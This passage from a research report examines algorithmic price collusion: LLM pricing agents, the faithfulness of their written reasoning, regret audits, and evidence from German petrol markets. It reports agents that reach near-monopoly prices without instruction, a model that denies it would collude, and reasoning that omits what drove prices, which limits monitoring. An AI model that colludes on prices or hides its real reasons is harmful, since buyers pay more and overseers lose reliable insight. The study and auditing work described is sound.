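Live testing is much slower. If each probe takes eight rounds, including the recovery, trying all 14 alternatives to the usual price takes 112 rounds. That is less than five days with hourly pricing and 16 weeks with daily pricing. All 3,150 probes would take almost three years with hourly pricing. The firm also could not create most of the starting states, because it does not control the rival's price.

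Demand and costs also change during the experiment, so the firm has to repeat each probe. With the amount of price noise assumed earlier, six repetitions are enough to detect a drop from 1.78 to 1.54. Testing the 14 alternatives would then take 672 rounds, which is 28 days if the firm sets prices hourly or nearly two years if it sets them daily. Randomizing the timing of the price changes helps separate the rival's response from changes in its costs.

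Nine of the 14 alternatives are below 1.78, so 54 of these 84 probes would be price cuts. If the benchmark results held, each cut would cost the firm 60% to 80% of one round's profit, and all 54 would cost it 32 to 43 rounds of profit. That is less than two days' profit with hourly pricing but more than a month's with daily pricing. The 30 price rises would also reduce profit, because the firm earns less in a round when it charges more than 1.78 and its rival stays at 1.78. If the rival does not retaliate, some of the cuts will make money instead.

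The test may also change how the rival responds. If the rival's program is still learning, it will learn from the repeated cuts and may respond differently to the last cut than to the first. The firm can freeze its own program during the experiment, but it cannot freeze the rival's.

Competition authorities may have better access than firms do. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies and courts could demand the pricing programs of firms they suspect and test them in a simulation of the industry. The authority would then have the competing firms' actual policies, but it would still need a good model of demand to calculate whether a price cut is profitable.

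## Language-model pricing agents and their written reasoning

A language-model agent can write down why it chose a price, unlike a Q-table or pricing network. If those reasons were reliable, a firm could read the agent's plans to learn how it would respond to a rival's price cut, without forcing any price changes. Several experiments have compared what such agents write with the prices they charge.

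### From prompt to price

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, designed an agent that several later experiments adapt. They placed two agents in the benchmark market for 300 rounds, both running on GPT-4, a model from OpenAI. In each round, an agent receives a prompt that contains:

1. An instruction to maximize long-run profit.
2. The cost of a unit, and wording that discourages extremely high prices.
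3. Both sellers' prices, and the agent's own sales and profits, for the last 100 rounds.
4. The plans and insights that the agent wrote in the previous round.
5. A request to explain its reasoning, write new plans and insights, and then set a price.

The model keeps no memory between rounds, so the agent's earlier thinking carries over only through its plans and insights. The prompt does not mention retaliation, coordination, or the fact that the rival is also a program.

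The state of a language-model pricing agent is the entire text of its prompt, so nobody can list all the states as they could for a small Q-table. Because the model also generates text partly at random, the same prompt can produce different prices, and one query is no longer enough to determine how the agent would respond to a price cut.

The written reasoning seems to let firms see what a pricing agent has learned. A manager can read it without any training, and a compliance officer can search it. In Keppo and colleagues' study, for example, one agent's stated reason for a price of 1.79 was "ensuring long-term sustainability by avoiding a potential price war".

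An agent's written reasoning can influence the price in the same reply only if the reasoning comes first, because a language model writes in sequence and each part depends on the parts before it. Fish and colleagues' agents explain themselves before they set a price, so the explanation can affect it. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the reply gives the price before the plan, so the plan can affect later prices but not that one.

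Even when a model writes its reasoning before choosing a price, the reasoning can still omit what influenced the choice. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, cite research in which models that used hints mentioned them in their reasoning less than 20% of the time. *Who Leads and Who Collects* therefore treats its agents' plans as descriptions, not as evidence of what drove the prices.

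Firms also can't rely on asking the model directly. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers. It replied that it would not, although their GPT-4 pricing agents had already reached high prices without being instructed to.

### How much the wording matters

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the opening instruction, P1 and P2, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. P1 added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 encouraged riskier experiments and noted that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales.

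Under P2, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, and the profit gain Δ was about 0.55. Under P1, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The agents with P1 also had the information in P2, since they consistently answered yes when Fish and colleagues asked them whether a lower price would sell more.

A firm would not have foreseen this difference from reading the two prompts. P1 contains nothing about rivals, and a sensible manager could easily have written it.

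Instructions also don't always have the effect that theory predicts. Fish and colleagues added a sentence to P2 saying that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which should make collusion harder to sustain. Prices hardly changed, averaging 1.685 instead of 1.689. The agents' plans became 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars, perhaps because the new sentence drew attention to the future. By contrast, when Keppo and colleagues gave two agents a discount factor of zero, the agents priced at the competitive level. The two studies used different models, but a precise instruction to ignore future profit is also much stronger than a preference for earlier profit.

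The tendency to charge high prices has persisted in models newer than GPT-4. In the 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Prices averaged 1.79 and Δ was about 0.43. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) ran both prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, but this time the average price under P2 was below the competitive price.

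### Price wars in the agents' plans

Fish and colleagues then searched the plans for a reason for the high prices. The plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. They compared those 239 with reference phrases about avoiding and starting price wars, and 221 were closer in meaning to the phrases about avoiding one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents given P1, the prompt that led to higher prices.

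This could be a coincidence, so they ran an experiment they call implantation. They reset a finished simulation to just before a given round and replaced the agent's plans with a sentence such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". They also erased the agent's insights, in case those contradicted the new plan, and had the model set the price again. They did this with three sentences, for both agents in rounds 2 to 13 of all 42 runs, which gave 3,024 new prices.

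The new prices were 0.039 higher on average than the original ones. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by 0.038. Since both versions of the experiment erased the insights, the erasure alone cannot explain the results.

Implantation shows that the plans affect prices, which nobody can establish just by reading them. It is weaker evidence that worries about price wars account for most of the increase. The implanted warnings raised prices by an average of 0.039, only 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and fewer than 0.3% of the agents' own sentences mentioned price wars. Fish and colleagues suggest that P1 makes agents cautious even when they don't write about it, noting that the implanted warnings raised prices by only 0.020 under P1, compared with 0.058 under P2.

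Fish and colleagues also checked whether the agents followed their rivals' prices. When the rival's price fell by 0.10, an agent with P1 lowered its own by about 0.010 in the next round, and an agent with P2 by about 0.002. They consider this consistent with rewards and punishments. But by the benchmark formulas, a seller that maximized only its current profit would cut its price by about 0.04, so ordinary competition would produce a larger response. In Garra's experiments, the response was stronger under P2, even though P2 led to lower prices.

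### Comparing stated reasons with behavior

Lee and Park tested more systematically whether agents' reasons match their behavior. They ran nine models in the two-seller market for 300 rounds at a time. Each agent saw only the last round's prices and its own cumulative profit, and had to reason step by step before it set a price. The researchers then built two graphs for each run:

1. For the stated graph, another language model listed every causal claim in the agent's reasoning. "My rival's lower price will reduce my sales", for instance, gives a link from the rival's price to the agent's sales. A link had to appear in at least 5 of the 300 rounds.
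2. For the behavioral graph, statistical tests looked for links in the recorded prices, sales and profits. The main test, Granger causality, adds a link from X to Y if past values of X improve a prediction of Y based on Y's own past.

To compare the graphs fairly, Lee and Park kept only four quantities: the agent's price, sales and profit, and the rival's price. Their score for structural faithfulness is:

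C = (1 + 3J + 2φ) / 6

J is the number of links that appear in both graphs divided by the number in at least one. The other term, φ, is the share of those shared links that point the same way. GPT-5 had a J of 0.917 and a φ of 0.935, which gives a score of 0.937. Two graphs with no links in common would score 0.17.

A graph can show that a rival's price matters without showing whether the agent means to undercut it or match it, so Lee and Park measured intent separately. They used word lists to classify each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They classified the agent's price as competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if it was above, and neutral if it was about equal. The intent gap compares how often each label applies to the reasoning and to the prices. It is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the reasoning and prices share no labels.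 If the reasoning were competitive in 60% of rounds and the prices in only 20%, with the rest neutral, the gap would be 0.12.

Lee and Park's profit scores need correcting because their competitive and monopoly profits, 0.183 and 0.316, match a formula that leaves out the parameter μ. With μ included, the profits should be 0.223 and 0.337, as in the earlier table for this market. On the published scale, perfectly competitive sellers would get a Δ of about 0.30 instead of 0. The fourth column below corrects for this.

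| Model | Runs | Published Δ | Corrected Δ | Structural faithfulness | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 0.978 | 0.79 | 0.678 | 0.096 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 0.561 | 0.30 | 0.937 | 0.232 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 0.370 | 0.08 | 0.861 | 0.029 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 0.181 | −0.14 | 0.892 | 0.226 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 10 | −0.298 | −0.69 | 0.856 | 0.333 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 6 | −0.815 | −1.29 | 0.773 | 0.463 |
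| Gemma 9B | 6 | −0.887 | −1.38 | 0.681 | 0.334 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 10 | −1.134 | −1.66 | 0.699 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6 | −2.196 | −2.90 | 0.672 | 0.352 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 earned clearly more than competitive profits. Even these averages are uncertain, because the prompt in half of each model's runs included a sentence on how lower prices can increase sales. Haiku's corrected Δ was 0.49 without that sentence and −0.32 with it, each based on three runs. Newer models have since replaced all nine that were tested.

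The same model can also behave very differently from one experiment to another. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a Δ of 0.79 when it ran all four sellers, even though collusion should be harder with more sellers. Those agents saw 20 rounds of prices and carried their plans forward, while Lee and Park's agents saw only one round. A firm therefore can't infer its agent's behavior from published results for the same model.

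### Faithful reasoning and high prices

Lee and Park report a rank correlation of −0.30 between Δ and structural faithfulness (p = 0.43) and conclude that the two are unrelated, but the scores in the table give a correlation of +0.50 (p ≈ 0.17). Nine models are too few to establish a relationship in either direction, but if one exists, models with more faithful reasoning may earn more. Without Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correlation is +0.95, possibly because the weaker models both reasoned badly and cut their prices to ruinous levels.

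Sonnet's low structural score partly reflects how stable its prices were and may have little to do with dishonest reasoning. In a three-seller version of the experiment, a typical group of Sonnet agents reached a price near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there. When prices barely move, statistical tests cannot detect what would move them, and a firm has the same problem with its sales log. In one such run, Sonnet's reasoning referred to every rival, but the tests found only one of the six possible links between the sellers' prices. GPT-5's prices moved more, with a price war in the middle of one run, and the tests found all six links in five of its six runs.

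The results on intent are clearer. Models with higher profits tended to have smaller intent gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across the nine models. Lee and Park report that the Claude models priced cooperatively when their written intentions were cooperative. The open-source models never used cooperative language. However, the measure counts two sellers who both hold a price of 1.90 as neutral, because neither prices above the other, so a small gap alone does not prove that an agent has disclosed its coordination.

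Lee and Park conclude from these results that monitoring an agent's reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard against collusion on its own. They are right that faithful reasoning does not show that an agent is competing, since GPT-5 had the highest structural score and still earned profits above the competitive level. A firm that approved agents whenever their stated reasons matched their behavior would have approved GPT-5.

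However, their experiment does not show that reading the reasoning would fail to reveal collusion. No person or program in the study tried to identify the collusive runs from the texts, so it provides no detection rate. Lee and Park themselves write that a regulator could identify coordination by the Claude models from the reasoning alone. It therefore makes sense for firms to read an agent's stated aims, but not to be reassured just because the account is honest.

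Firms would need to read their agents' written reasoning with some care. Fish and colleagues' agents seldom mentioned price wars even when prices were near the monopoly level, so a search for that phrase would miss most of their reasoning. It would also raise false alarms. In one of Keppo and colleagues' experiments, five agents never settled on a common price, but one still warned that undercutting could lead to a price war.

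An agent's reasoning also shows only one side of the market. In Keppo and colleagues' failed pairing of an agent with a Q-learner, the agent wrote that holding its price at 1.59 would foster cooperation, but the Q-learner was frozen and could not learn from this. The text may have described the agent's plan accurately, but the agent was mistaken about its rival.

### Telling agents not to collude

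If wording can raise prices, a firm might be able to lower them by adding a sentence to the prompt. Keppo and colleagues tested this in five runs with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Two patient agents had charged an average of 2.31, or 57% above the competitive price. When instructed to avoid collusion, they charged 1.04, or 29% below the competitive price.

This is a large effect, but at 1.04 each seller earns only about a tenth of its competitive profit. Keppo and colleagues note that firms may have little incentive to use such an instruction, and that an authority may be unable to verify that they did.

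Other experiments found weaker effects. Garra added a warning to the prompt that someone was monitoring the market, and compared it with two interventions from outside. One reduced the profits that agents saw when prices stayed above the competitive level, to imitate the damages a cartel might expect to pay. The other added a third seller that chose random prices around 1.47. The table gives the results for P1, with seven runs per row:

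| Intervention | Average price | Price index (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | −0.367 | 0 |

The index uses prices, so it is not comparable with Δ. The last row uses a lower competitive price of 1.38 because of the extra seller. The warning more than halved the price increase, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price.

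The damages worked better even though Garra never told the agents about them. The agents saw only that high prices earned less than before. Garra searched their plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" but found no clear sign that any agent had recognized the hidden rule, so someone who read only the plans would not have learned why prices fell.

*Institutional AI* (2026) compared a prompt that banned collusion with outside enforcement, in a market where sellers choose quantities instead of prices. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the enforcement reduced collusion and the ban did not. *Institutional AI* also included GPT-5-mini, so the choice of model alone may not explain why the instruction worked so well for Keppo and colleagues. A firm that adds such an instruction has to test it with its own model and prompt.

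### Measuring prices instead of reading reasons

Keppo and colleagues doubt that anyone can currently explain why these agents collude. They used a version of DeepSeek-R1 whose weights are public. They quote its reasoning but say the quotes do not explain how it arrives at a price. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the computations inside a network, also cannot yet fully describe how such models turn inputs into outputs. A firm that rents a model over the internet usually cannot study it this way because it has no access to the weights.

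The firms that deploy these models have no better insight into them, so Keppo and colleagues consider measuring outcomes the only feasible diagnosis. High prices also harm buyers whatever the reason. Keppo and colleagues compare the models with human executives, whose private reasoning authorities can't verify either.

That position is reasonable for judging harm but too pessimistic about finding causes. Fish and colleagues found one cause of higher prices by changing the agents' plans, without looking inside the model. A firm can run the same kind of test on a copy of its own agent if it has kept the prompts and plans.

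Keppo and colleagues' own results show how much of the outcome depends on the rival. They ran each of these pairings ten times:

| Pair of agents | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, both with full price histories | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one that values only current profit | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but one cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |

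A firm in this market could keep the same model and prompt and still see its price fall from 1.80 to 1.62 because its rival changed a line in its own prompt. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion between such agents is fragile. But in their results for GPT-5-mini, the same two differences left prices 36% and 42% above the competitive level.

Measuring outcomes has a difficulty of its own, because it requires the right competitive price. Keppo and colleagues also tested markets with three, four and five patient agents, but compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. By the benchmark formulas, that price falls as sellers join:

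| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for this number of sellers | Published increase (over 1.47) | Increase over the right price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

With five sellers, even the lowest price in the final round (the measure used in the last row) averaged 15% above the competitive level, although the published figure suggests that competition had almost returned.

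## Auditing prices and profits for signs of coordination

Outside a simulation, nobody knows the competitive price for certain, so an auditor cannot simply check whether a firm's prices are above it. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that does not require knowing that price. Without inspecting the pricing model, the auditor uses the seller's prices and sales to estimate how much profit the seller passed up. A competing seller charges roughly the most profitable price given its rivals' prices, so it passes up very little. A seller that keeps its price high alongside a rival passes up the extra profit it could have earned by undercutting.

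Sales data also come from the real market, so they are harder to game than a simulator. Hartline and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars polluted less in official tests than on the road.

### Calibrated regret

The audit measures calibrated regret, also known as swap regret. This is the profit per round that a seller gave up by not replacing each price it charged with the best single alternative to that price:

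R = max over σ of (1/T) · Σ [ (σ(pₜ) − c) · xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) · xₜ(pₜ) ]

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price in round t, and c is the cost of a unit. The quantity xₜ(p) is what the seller would have sold at price p in round t, with its rivals' prices unchanged. A swap rule σ replaces some prices with others, for example "charge 1.60 whenever the price was 1.78". The formula uses the most profitable swap rule.

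In the benchmark market, each seller earns 0.323 a round when both always charge 1.78. If one of them had charged 1.61 instead, it would have earned 0.355, so its calibrated regret is 0.032, or 10% of its profit. If both sellers charge the competitive price, calibrated regret is zero.

The formula leaves out retaliation because it holds the rival's price fixed. In the earlier example, a rival responded to a cut with one round at 1.54, which made the cut unprofitable overall. The seller's calibrated regret is still 0.032. The auditor therefore gets the same result whether the programs deter each other from undercutting or have never discovered that it is profitable, and does not need to know their off-path behavior. But a seller can fail the audit simply because it correctly anticipated its rival's response. Hartline and colleagues accept this, and consider learning methods that account for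 rivals' reactions a problem for pricing.

A simpler measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues show how a seller could evade it. In their example, two sellers have unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and buyers value each product at anything from 0 to 1. The second seller always charges 0.66. The first can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less, and charges them 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66. Under the paper's assumptions, the first seller earns 0.178 per buyer, while no single price would have earned more than 0.177, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. Calibrated regret, however, detects that the seller could have raised its profit to 0.191 by replacing 0.66 with 0.60.

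Prices that move together do not count against a seller in this audit. Hotels in a business district, for example, all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) go further in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proving that, in some games, common kinds of learners cannot keep calibrated regret low without generating information that a player can profit from. They conclude that rules against every implicit exchange of information between algorithms would also prohibit learning to compete.

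### What the auditor needs

For every round, the seller's log must contain the price, the amount sold, and the program's probability of choosing each possible price. The auditor does not need the code or the rivals' prices.

The probabilities let the auditor estimate sales at prices the seller did not charge in a given round. Suppose a program charges 1.60 in a random 2% of rounds and sells 0.592 units each time. The auditor divides 0.592 by 0.02 and records 29.6 for those rounds and zero for all others. The average over all rounds is then 0.592, the correct figure for a price of 1.60. The test has four steps:

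1. Estimate sales at every price in every round.
2. Calculate calibrated regret for each unit cost in a range the auditor considers possible, and keep the lowest result.
3. Add a margin for statistical error, which is larger if the seller experimented less.
4. Pass the seller if the total is at most 2r, where r is the regret the auditor is willing to tolerate.

A seller passes if its prices were close to the most profitable ones for at least one cost in the range. Hartline and colleagues call such a seller "plausibly non-collusive".

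A seller that prices badly or experiments too little also fails the audit, so failing does not prove collusion. For instance, the sellers described earlier who drifted to a monopoly price of 1 by misjudging demand would fail, because each earned 0.50 a round and could have earned 0.56 by charging 0.75. Hartline and colleagues consider such failures acceptable because algorithms that pass are readily available.

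The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. They prove that the test is reliable once the number of rounds reaches

T = 2 · ln(2k²/α) · (k · P / r)² · (1/m + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price, α is the accepted chance of error, and m is the lowest probability the program gives any price. The benchmark market has 15 prices, the highest about 1.97. With r at 0.01, α at 5% and m at 1%, the formula requires 1.6 trillion rounds. At one price per second, that would take more than 50,000 years. The seller would also have to price at random in 15% of rounds, which would cost a competitive seller about 3% of its profit.

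The formula gives an amount of data that is always enough, so a smaller amount may work in practice. But almost no firm could collect the amount needed for the guarantee.

### Testing sellers that avoid some prices

Many sellers never try certain prices and would automatically fail the 2024 test. A shop may charge 2.99 but never 3.00, for example. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, solve this problem by making the assumption about untried prices that is least favorable to the seller. The auditor assumes that the seller would have sold as much at an untried price as at the nearest lower price it did try. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes every buyer would have bought.

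This hardly matters for 3.00, which is so close to 2.99, but it matters a great deal for a seller that never experiments. Suppose a seller in the benchmark market always charges the competitive price of 1.47 and sells 0.47 units a round. The auditor must allow that the seller might have sold just as much at 1.97. The seller then appears to have given up 0.24 a round, which is more than its profit, and it fails the audit. A competitive firm therefore cannot pass just by keeping its price fixed.

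The 2025 version can also work without recorded probabilities if the program changes its pricing slowly, because the auditor can estimate them from how often each price appeared in a period. But the refined test still needs at least about 640 million rounds of data, according to its formula, in the benchmark market with the same r and α.

Both versions judge only what a program did. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, a seller flips a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, and passes the audit if the coin picks the competitive one.

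### Why the auditor has to know the seller's costs

A seller that gives up profit at its true cost may appear to give up nothing at a higher one. The table shows this for a benchmark seller whose true unit cost is 1, when both sellers always charge 1.78:

| Unit cost the auditor assumes | Most profitable price against a rival at 1.78 | Apparent regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.032 |
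| 1.10 | 1.65 | 0.017 |
| 1.20 | 1.70 | 0.006 |
| 1.30 | 1.75 | 0.001 |
| 1.35 | 1.78 | 0 |

The last row is the case mentioned earlier, in which 1.78 is the competitive price. But a smaller error by the auditor can also let the seller pass. If r is 0.01, the limit is 0.02. Without the error margin, the seller then fails if the auditor knows its cost is 1, but passes if the auditor considers costs up to 1.10 possible.

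Hartline and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in simulations. In each of 100 runs, two Q-learners without memory, with true costs of 0.10 and 0.20, competed for a million rounds. They usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, twice the example threshold of 0.006, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. An auditor who considered 0.30 possible would therefore have passed the seller. Nobody had lied about costs, since both programs used the true ones.

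The paper compares these estimates directly with the threshold, without allowing for error. Its formula gives an error margin of about 150 at 95% confidence, so no seller could have passed the full test. For now, calibrated regret is more useful as an estimate than as a test with a guaranteed error rate.

Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating the industry to narrow the range of possible costs. Narrowing the range is easier for a retailer with supplier invoices than for a landlord whose costs are hidden, as in the Boston example.

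### High prices without threats

An authority might instead prohibit algorithms that punish price cuts. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that this would not be enough. The Quanta Magazine article mentioned earlier describes the proof.

In the main model, two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, buyers pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller gets every sale. The competitive price is therefore close to zero. The first seller uses a no-regret learner, a program whose average shortfall in profit against the best fixed price in hindsight shrinks towards zero whatever its rival does. The second seller draws its prices from fixed probabilities and never reacts to anything.

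Suppose the second seller is equally likely to charge any price between 0 and 1. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p × (1 − p) on average. Its average earnings are highest at a price of 0.50, so the learner settles there and earns 0.25 a round. The second seller undercuts it half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns an average of 0.125 a round. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, although neither seller has threatened the other.

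The second seller can do better by choosing higher prices more often. It can set the probabilities so that the learner earns about 0.37 at any price from 0.37 up to nearly 1. A small adjustment then makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. Each seller earns about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74 on average, roughly three quarters of the monopoly price.

The second seller does not need to find this ideal strategy. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices end up well above the competitive level as long as the second seller earns at least as much as it would by choosing prices uniformly at random. The learner's owner also benefits from the high prices.

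A ban on algorithms that punish rivals would allow both programs. A forced-deviation test would find no punishment by the second seller, because its prices do not depend on its rival's. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to include such cases.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that this is not collusion, because only the second seller behaves non-competitively. The learner finds the most profitable price for the demand it faces, as any good pricing program should. Hartline is right that it would be odd to blame the learner's owner. But the two sides disagree mainly about whether to call this collusion, since both accept that the prices are not competitive and that banning threats would not prevent them.

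Calibrated regret identifies the second seller. In the example with evenly random prices, that seller could have earned almost 0.50 a round by always charging just below 0.50. It earned 0.125, so its regret is about 0.375. The learner can pass the same audit, and its owner could check its own data thoroughly and find nothing wrong. The audit therefore guarantees competitive prices only if every seller has to pass it. Hartline adds that a regulator may struggle to tell a manipulative seller from a naive one that prices without optimizing, and would have to regulate both.

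### Screening a whole market

A market screen searches the prices of many firms for patterns that are unlikely under competition. It needs less information about each firm than a regret audit does, but its results are less conclusive. Calzolari therefore suggested in his workshop talk that authorities screen marketplaces first and demand firms' algorithms only where a screen raises suspicion.

Hagman (2024), a student thesis, screens German petrol prices from 2014 to 2016 for pairs of brands that charge more when their stations are close to each other. Nearby competitors should normally push prices down, so Hagman considers collusion the likely explanation. The suspicious stations passed on cost changes in the same way as other stations, so a screen for unusual responses to costs would have missed them. The data end before self-learning pricing software became widely available in Germany,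 so a suspicious pattern need not come from such software.

Some screens come closer to a regret audit. Hartline and colleagues describe one that Chassang and co-authors developed for procurement auctions, where firms bid for contracts. It allows costs to change from one auction to the next, but it requires data on every firm's bids.

### What the German petrol study found

The study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues is the best evidence on learned pricing from a real market. It could use detailed price data because German stations must report their prices to a public database. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that information about firms' pricing software is rarely available.

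The sudden changes from which they inferred adoption were in four aspects of each station's pricing:

- how many times a day it changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
- how strongly it responded to crude oil prices
- how strongly it responded to local weather

For each measure of a station's pricing, the researchers found the week with the clearest statistical break. They counted a station as an adopter of pricing software if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition, and most breaks came in the summer of 2017, around the time vendors were advertising the software.

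Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't. A well-run station, for example, might buy the software and also raise its margins for other reasons. To address this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software, since a brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology. This works only if the brands that promoted the software did not also change something else that raised margins.

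With this method, they estimate that adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. Stations without local competitors saw no increase. In the markets with two or three stations described earlier, margins were almost 40% higher where every station had adopted than where none had. The exact size is less certain, since the Marketing Science Institute's summary of a later talk by one of the researchers gives 30% (MSI, 2024).

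After every station in a market had adopted a pricing algorithm, stations became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but not more likely to follow price increases. The immediate cuts could be the punishment seen in simulations, but simply matching a rival's lower price would look similar, so they are weaker evidence of coordination than the difference between full and partial adoption.

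Calzolari, summarizing an early version of the study, adds that margins took about a year to rise, and he compares this delay to the learning seen in experiments. The comparison is loose, because a station that changes its price ten times a day makes 3,650 changes in a year, whereas Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed 850,000 rounds. Commercial software may learn much faster, or the delay may have another cause.

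Assad and colleagues could not tell whether competing petrol stations used the same pricing software. Harrington (2024) writes that software from A2i Systems was widely adopted in Germany. If rivals shared a vendor, its software might have used their combined data to coordinate their prices, which is different from separate programs learning to coordinate. Assad and colleagues therefore recommend that authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software.

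### What one station owner would have seen

Suppose an owner with one competitor in town earns a margin of 8 cents a litre, and both adopt the software in the summer of 2017. The owner's margin barely changes for about a year, then rises by almost 40%, to about 11 cents.

If the weekly margin normally varied by about 2 cents, seven weeks of data before and after would usually be enough for the owner to detect the increase. But the owner would be comparing weeks more than a year apart, so changes in wholesale prices, traffic or nearby roadworks could also explain it.

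The owner might not suspect anything either, because a higher margin would look like the software working as advertised. Assad and colleagues note that their average estimate of 15% is in line with the profit gains that software developers claim in other markets.

The study revealed the problem through comparisons with stations that had no competitors and stations whose competitors had not adopted pricing algorithms. A single station's records don't include data on either group. A German owner could in theory download the public price data and repeat part of the study, including the search for signs that the competitor had adopted an algorithm. But few other industries publish such data, and even a careful owner could not tell from the national pattern why the margin had risen at one particular station.

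### What a firm, a platform and an authority can observe

A platform such as Airbnb or eBay is in a better position to check for coordination than its sellers are, because it sees what all of them charge and sell on its site. An authority could collect the most data, but it usually has to request it.

| Information | Firm | Platform | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's prices and sales | Yes | Yes, on its own site | On request |
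| The firm's costs | Mostly | Only if sellers enter them | On request, but hard to verify |
| The probability of each price | If the software records it | If it supplies the software | If sellers have to keep it |
| Rivals' prices | Often | Yes, on its own site | Yes, from public data or on request |
| Rivals' sales | Rarely | Yes, on its own site | On request |
| Rivals' software | Rarely | If it supplies the software | Through a census or on request |

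A firm can estimate its own calibrated regret more easily than an outsider can, because it knows most of its costs. High regret at those costs would be a useful warning, but low regret would show only that the firm was responding well to its rivals' current prices, which might be too high.

Platforms could help auditors learn sellers' costs. Hartline and colleagues point out that when sellers enter their costs into a platform's pricing tool, the platform can record them, and an auditor can check whether prices are competitive for those costs. Sellers could overstate their costs, but they would then have made a false statement that someone could check against their invoices.

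*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that single-firm tests cannot detect coordination that lies only in the relation between firms' bids, so finding it requires data from several firms.

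## What a firm can monitor in practice

A firm could run some of these tests itself, but probably nobody inside it has everything needed to do so. If a retailer rents its pricing software, for example, the vendor has the model, the retailer's data team knows which inputs go to the vendor, and managers see the margins. The lawyers who would have to defend the prices often have access to none of these.

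In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech of May 2026, Daniel Glad listed the people who might notice that pricing software was helping competitors to coordinate. Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, named engineers, data scientists, product managers, the account managers who sell the software, and compliance staff "if they were consulted at all". Some of these people work for the software vendor. The list gives prosecutors many possible witnesses, but it also means that a firm may have no single employee with the full picture, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) points out.

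### Why nobody looks

Vendors have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. Assad and colleagues note that developers of pricing software reveal little about their algorithms beyond advertising that the software uses artificial intelligence. A customer may not even know whether the software it rents follows a written rule or learns.

Frequent updates leave less time to review each version. In the earlier example with hourly pricing, testing 14 alternative prices in a live market, with six repetitions, took 28 days. If the vendor releases a new version every week, it will release three more before the test of the first one ends.

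Success is probably the biggest obstacle to monitoring, as it was for the petrol station owner. A manager will look for the cause the same day if margins fall by 10%, but if they rise by 10% after the firm buys new software, the manager has met a target and the vendor has a satisfied customer, so neither has much reason to investigate.

### Reviewing 480,000 prices a day

A retailer that reprices 20,000 products every hour makes 480,000 pricing decisions a day. A reviewer who checks 200 of them in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each and sees about 0.04% of the total. At that rate, the retailer would need 2,400 reviewers to check every decision.

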